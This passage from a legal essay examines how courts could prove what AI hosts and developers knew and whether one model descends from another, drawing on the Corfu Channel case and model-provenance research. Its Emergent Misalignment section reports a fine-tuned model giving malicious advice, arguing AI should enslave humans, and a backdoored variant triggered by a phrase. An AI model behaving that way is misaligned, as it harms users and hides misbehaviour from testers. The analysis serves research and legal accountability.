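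Albania therefore had a duty to warn approaching ships. Its lookouts had reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned it. The Court held Albania responsible for the deaths and damage because of this failure, without finding that it had helped lay the mines.

An editorial comment on the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case*, argues that the looser rule on evidence in practice shifted the burden of proof. That goes a little too far, since Britain failed to prove collusion and proved knowledge only with the help of the experts' test. But once Britain had shown that the channel was easy to watch and that Albania was watching it, Albania gained little by simply denying knowledge.

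### What a host's control of its servers proves

A company that hosts fine-tuning controls its servers much as Albania controlled its waters. By analogy, this control does not prove that the host knew what a particular customer was doing. But the customer's victims cannot inspect the servers, so a court would have good reason to accept indirect evidence of what the host knew.

Suppose a customer's model writes 40,000 nearly identical messages posing as a bank in one week. The host advertises that it monitors for fraud, and it closed two similar accounts that month. An expert could run a test like the monastery experiment in Corfu Channel by putting the same messages through the monitoring software the host used at the time. If the software raises an alarm, and the host cannot explain what its staff did about the original alarm, a court could reasonably infer that the host knew. If the software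 raises no alarm, the claimant would have to argue that the host should have known, which is enough for negligence but not for aiding a fraud.

Albania's close watch over the channel counted against it, but a host that avoided monitoring for that reason would benefit only where a claimant must prove actual knowledge. The same is true of avoiding research like Google's into LaMDA.

Before release, a developer of open weights has exclusive control of the model, and often nobody else has seen its test results. A court could therefore accept indirect evidence of what the developer knew when it published the weights. The developer loses exclusive control after release, so there is less reason to relax the rules of evidence against it, and the court could ask for more direct proof that it later learned of a particular derivative.

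### How certain a court must be

International law has no single standard of proof. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) describes four that courts use. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is the strictest. Clear and convincing evidence makes a claim highly probable, a preponderance of evidence makes it more likely than not, and prima facie evidence is enough only until the other side rebuts it. In the Bosnian genocide case, the International Court of Justice asked for "fully conclusive" evidence, which the paper places close to the strictest standard.

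Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty as model disputes, because the attackers hide and the evidence is on someone else's machines. Some writers would therefore make a state prove its innocence if an attack came from its infrastructure. Chen and colleagues, a group of Chinese and European lawyers, find no such rule in existing law. They cite a 2015 report in which United Nations experts said that an attack's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The prevailing view, they say, is that a state needs stronger evidence the more severely it intends to respond.

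A standard of proof that rises with the stakes would suit disputes about models too. A model-sharing site can remove a model on fairly modest evidence, because it can restore the model if the removal was a mistake. Civil courts usually award damages if a claim is more likely true than not. A prosecutor who accuses a developer's staff of knowingly helping a fraud needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, so records that justify removing a model may not be enough to convict them.

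The parties may also dispute how evidence was obtained. Britain had swept the Corfu Channel without Albania's consent, and the Court condemned this as a violation of Albanian sovereignty but still used what the sweep had found. Among Chen and colleagues, the Chinese lawyers would not let a state base a public accusation on unlawfully gathered evidence, while the Europeans would treat the gathering as a separate wrong. A similar problem arises when a researcher breaks a chatbot's terms of use to show that it gives out poison recipes. The European view seems better here, since a company could otherwise use its own terms to keep evidence of a danger out of court.

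### Which records prove what

Different records support different accusations, and they are in different hands.

| Record | What it helps to prove | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, grants, contracts for computing | Support | Developer and modifier |
| Specifications, work messages, records of shared staff | Instructions or direction | Developer and modifier |
| Access logs, account controls, the power to revoke | Capacity to intervene | The host |
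| Abuse reports, filter alerts, internal test results | Knowledge | Whoever received or produced them |
| Announcements, product pages, model names | Endorsement | Anyone who saved a copy |

A contract that only fixes a price is evidence of support, but one with a specification attached may also prove instructions. If a developer has lent engineers to a partner, the most useful record is probably the project's change history, which shows who added each set of training data and who approved it. In the hospital group example, that history might show that the manager added the patient records alone, at night, and that the developer's engineers never opened the file.

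Evidence that a host could have acted is easy to overestimate, because it does not show that the host had a reason to act. If a log shows that a host could have closed an account on March 3, an abuse report dated March 2 shows that it had a reason to, and the two records together are much stronger evidence than either alone. If the report sat unread in a neglected inbox, it is weak evidence that the host actually knew of the abuse but good evidence that it should have known.

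Some records may not exist by the time a victim asks for them. Microsoft keeps only the verdict of its safety check on a fine-tuned model, and any company may routinely delete old logs. A victim should therefore ask the company early to preserve its records. When a stranger modifies an open model, the developer may have no record of that person, and the only trace may be a download log at the site that distributed the weights.

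The modifier can also lack evidence. Williams and colleagues note that modifiers often know little about the original model. A small firm sued by a customer may therefore be unable to show that the fault was already in the closed model it modified.

### Proving that one model descends from another

A modifier may deny having used the developer's model. Researchers have developed two main ways to check. One compares the two models' weights, and the other compares their answers.

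*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether two models share a starting point by comparing their weights. Training starts from random numbers, which leave a model's internal units in an arbitrary order, and fine-tuning normally changes the units without rearranging them. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If units usually pair with those in the same position, such as the tenth with the tenth, the models almost certainly share a starting point, and if the pairs are scattered, they probably don't.

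Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 2, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One derivative had received additional training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own, which is above the one-third threshold at which the EU treats a modifier as a provider. Even a modification of that size, then, need not hide a model's origin. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2 70B.

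Someone who modifies a model can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the model's units, which does not affect its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that first works out which units correspond. It withstood shuffling and the retraining of whole layers but, unlike the first version, it does not give an exact probability of error. Both versions need the weights of both models, so a claimant who suspects a hosted chatbot would first have to persuade its owner to provide them or a court to order their disclosure.

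The alternative requires only the ability to send prompts to the models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next word or piece of a word. They then repeat the count between the suspect and unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, the test treats it as a derivative.

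In experiments with over 600 small models, 90–95% of the models the test identified as derivatives were derivatives, and it found 80–90% of all the derivatives. Nikolić and colleagues explain that two medical models may agree often enough to look related just because different companies trained them on similar textbooks. Very heavy fine-tuning can also hide a real connection, and badly chosen comparison models can cause either mistake.

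*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) identifies related models using 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model answers wrongly, confidently and in an unusual way, much as a teacher detects copying from shared mistakes. A derivative of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answers as the original to 39 of these questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so for 10. Across 770 pairs, the method found 87.8% of related models and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. At the same error rate, four earlier methods found between 7% and 19%, but much of that gap came from differences in how the testers had to phrase their prompts. When the format was the same for every model, the best earlier method found 81.6%.

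A false-positive rate of 1% can still produce many false accusations. If a developer screened 10,000 models, of which 100 descended from its own, a test with Stemma's accuracy would find about 88 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 99 of the other 9,900. More than half of the accused modifiers would be innocent. The test is much more useful when other evidence already points to one suspect. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

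Neither question-based study tested cases where the person modifying a model deliberately tries to hide its origin. Even ordinary fine-tuning can defeat some older methods. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) found that TRAP, one of these, did no better than chance on most of the fine-tuned or merged versions of Mistral-7B, while the newer methods recognised nearly all of them.

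Distillation needs different evidence, because a student model may behave like its teacher without sharing any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that existing tests for distillation often rely on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the teacher's owner adds to its answers before anyone copies them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a pattern designed to be easier for a student model to absorb. When the teacher's answers were equally good, this pattern reduced the expected false positive rate from 9% to 1%. A developer that added no watermark may find it hard to prove the copying later.

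### Why descent does not prove control

Chen and colleagues separate technical attribution, which traces a cyberattack to its source, from legal attribution, which makes it a state's act. Testing whether one model descends from another provides only technical attribution. It can show that a fraudster's model began as Llama, but Llama's licence allows anyone to modify it, and the test gives the same result for a stranger's derivative as for a contractor's. Miqu-70B, for example, descends from Meta's weights, but that doesn't show that Meta directed Mistral's work or leaked the result.

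The International Court of Justice was similarly cautious about the mines. Britain argued that Yugoslavia was the only neighbouring country with mines of that type. The judges found that Britain had not established this, and that it would not have led to a firm conclusion even if true.

Two models can also be "related" because one was built from the other or because both came from an older model. A victim who knew only that the models were related could not tell whether a derivative came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which different companies published.

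Descent is still worth proving, because a developer can hardly be liable for a defective component if its model is not in the product. Descent also determines which original model an expert should test.

### Comparing the derivative with the original

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing liability by running the same tests on the original model and the modified version. If the original does not produce the harmful output, "at least not with statistical significance", the modification must be the cause and only the modifier is liable. If the original produces it in a significant number of cases, the original developer is liable. If both contribute, the victim can claim the full amount from either.

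The following numbers are invented. An expert puts the same 1,000 questions about medicines to both models. The original gives 2 dangerous answers and the derivative gives 180:

- Original model: 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2%
- Derivative: 180 ÷ 1,000 = 18%
- Increase: 17.8 percentage points

If the original model's 2 failures are among the derivative's 180, the modification accounts for the other 178, or about 99% of the total. The modifier would probably be solely liable under Hacker and Holweg's rule.

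The word "probably" is necessary because the rule does not specify how many failures are significant. With only 2 failures in 1,000, the original model's true failure rate could plausibly be from about 0.02% to 0.7%. A rate of 0.2% would mean 2,000 dangerous answers a day for a service that receives a million such questions a day. A court should therefore decide what failure rate is acceptable before it sees the results, and set it lower for overdoses than for bad recipes.

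If the original model had given 60 dangerous answers, both companies would have contributed. The court might make the developer bear a third of the final cost for the 60 original failures and the modifier two thirds for the 120 additional ones, although Hacker and Holweg do not prescribe such a formula. If the original had given 175, the difference of 5 could easily be chance, and the fault would be the developer's. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that discriminates when assessing car insurance applicants. If the original model discriminates in the same way, they would let the modifier and the company using the chatbot recover from the original developer everything they paid.

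The expert should also ask both models the injured woman's own question, because an average over 1,000 questions can hide a bad result on that one. Each model should be asked many times, since its answer may vary. If the original model gives the dangerous dose in 300 out of 1,000 attempts, its good average is little help to its developer. The expert should use the same settings, instructions and filters as the chatbot did, since a difference in any of these could be mistaken for an effect of the fine-tuning.

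Even when the comparison favours the developer, Hacker and Holweg would hold it liable in some cases where it gave inadequate instructions or did not warn about limitations it knew of.

### When the comparison misleads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did.

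Under Hacker and Holweg's rule, the modifier alone would be liable. The comparison shows that the fine-tuning was the cause, but not that the modifier was careless. A firm that trains a programming assistant on bad code has reason to expect more bad code, but before 2025 it had little reason to expect dangerous advice about medicines. In a control experiment, training on almost the same code had no such effect when the user in each training example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A modifier could easily overlook such a small difference in the data.

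The original model may also have contributed. The same data had a weaker effect on the open models that Betley's team tried, so the outcome depends partly on which model the modifier starts from. Researchers at OpenAI later linked the effect to a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that the fine-tuning strengthened. The pattern was associated with morally dubious characters in the model's original training text. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning cannot reveal the original's contribution, because the original never misbehaves in the test. A better experiment would fine-tune several original models on the modifier's data. If only one of them went badly wrong, that would suggest that something in that model contributed, and its developer would have more to explain.

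In the invented example, the original model may have given only 2 dangerous answers because it refused most of the questions. To check, the expert could remove its refusals without using any of the modifier's data and test it again. If this third version gave 170 dangerous answers, nearly all the dangerous content was already in the original model, but its refusals blocked it. The modifier would still be responsible for removing that safeguard, but the victim would also have evidence for a separate claim that the developer had released the model with too weak a safeguard.

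The comparison can also miss a harmful modification. Betley's team trained another version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. An expert who did not know the phrase would find little difference between that version and the original. This is another reason to replay the victim's conversation, if anyone has kept it.

### A repository of original models

The comparison requires the original model. Copies of old open weights usually survive somewhere, but a hosted model can become unavailable when its developer retires it, and OpenAI will retire several in January 2027. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit unmodified versions of their models. They consider it feasible because the files range from gigabytes to terabytes, although the training data would be too large and sensitive to include.

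Developers would have a strong reason to deposit their models. If a developer had not done so, courts could presume that the model was defective or the developer at fault, and the developer would have to prove that the original did not produce the harmful output. It could do this with verifiable documents, or by showing the model to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. EU courts can already presume a defect when a defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose, but Hacker and Holweg accept that their broader presumption would need new legislation.

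The proposal goes further than the Corfu Channel judgment, in which the court held that control alone did not shift the burden of proof. The difference is justified because a developer can easily keep a copy of its own model and a victim often can't. But the presumption should apply only after the claimant has shown that the harmful model descends from the developer's. Otherwise anyone could force a developer to defend a model that had nothing to do with the injury.

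A central store of unreleased weights would be an obvious target for thieves. It would be safer for each developer to keep a sealed copy and deposit only a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For a hosted model, the sealed copy should include the filters and standing instructions the company used with it, because the weights alone may behave quite differently from the service customers saw. Small developers could keep their open models in a public archive at little cost.

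Hacker and Holweg also want a voluntary register where modifiers would record the main features of their derivatives. Established businesses might use it to show that they had been careful, but criminals would not. In cases involving criminals, an expert may have the original model but no copy of the derivative, and can then compare the original only with the output that the victim saved.
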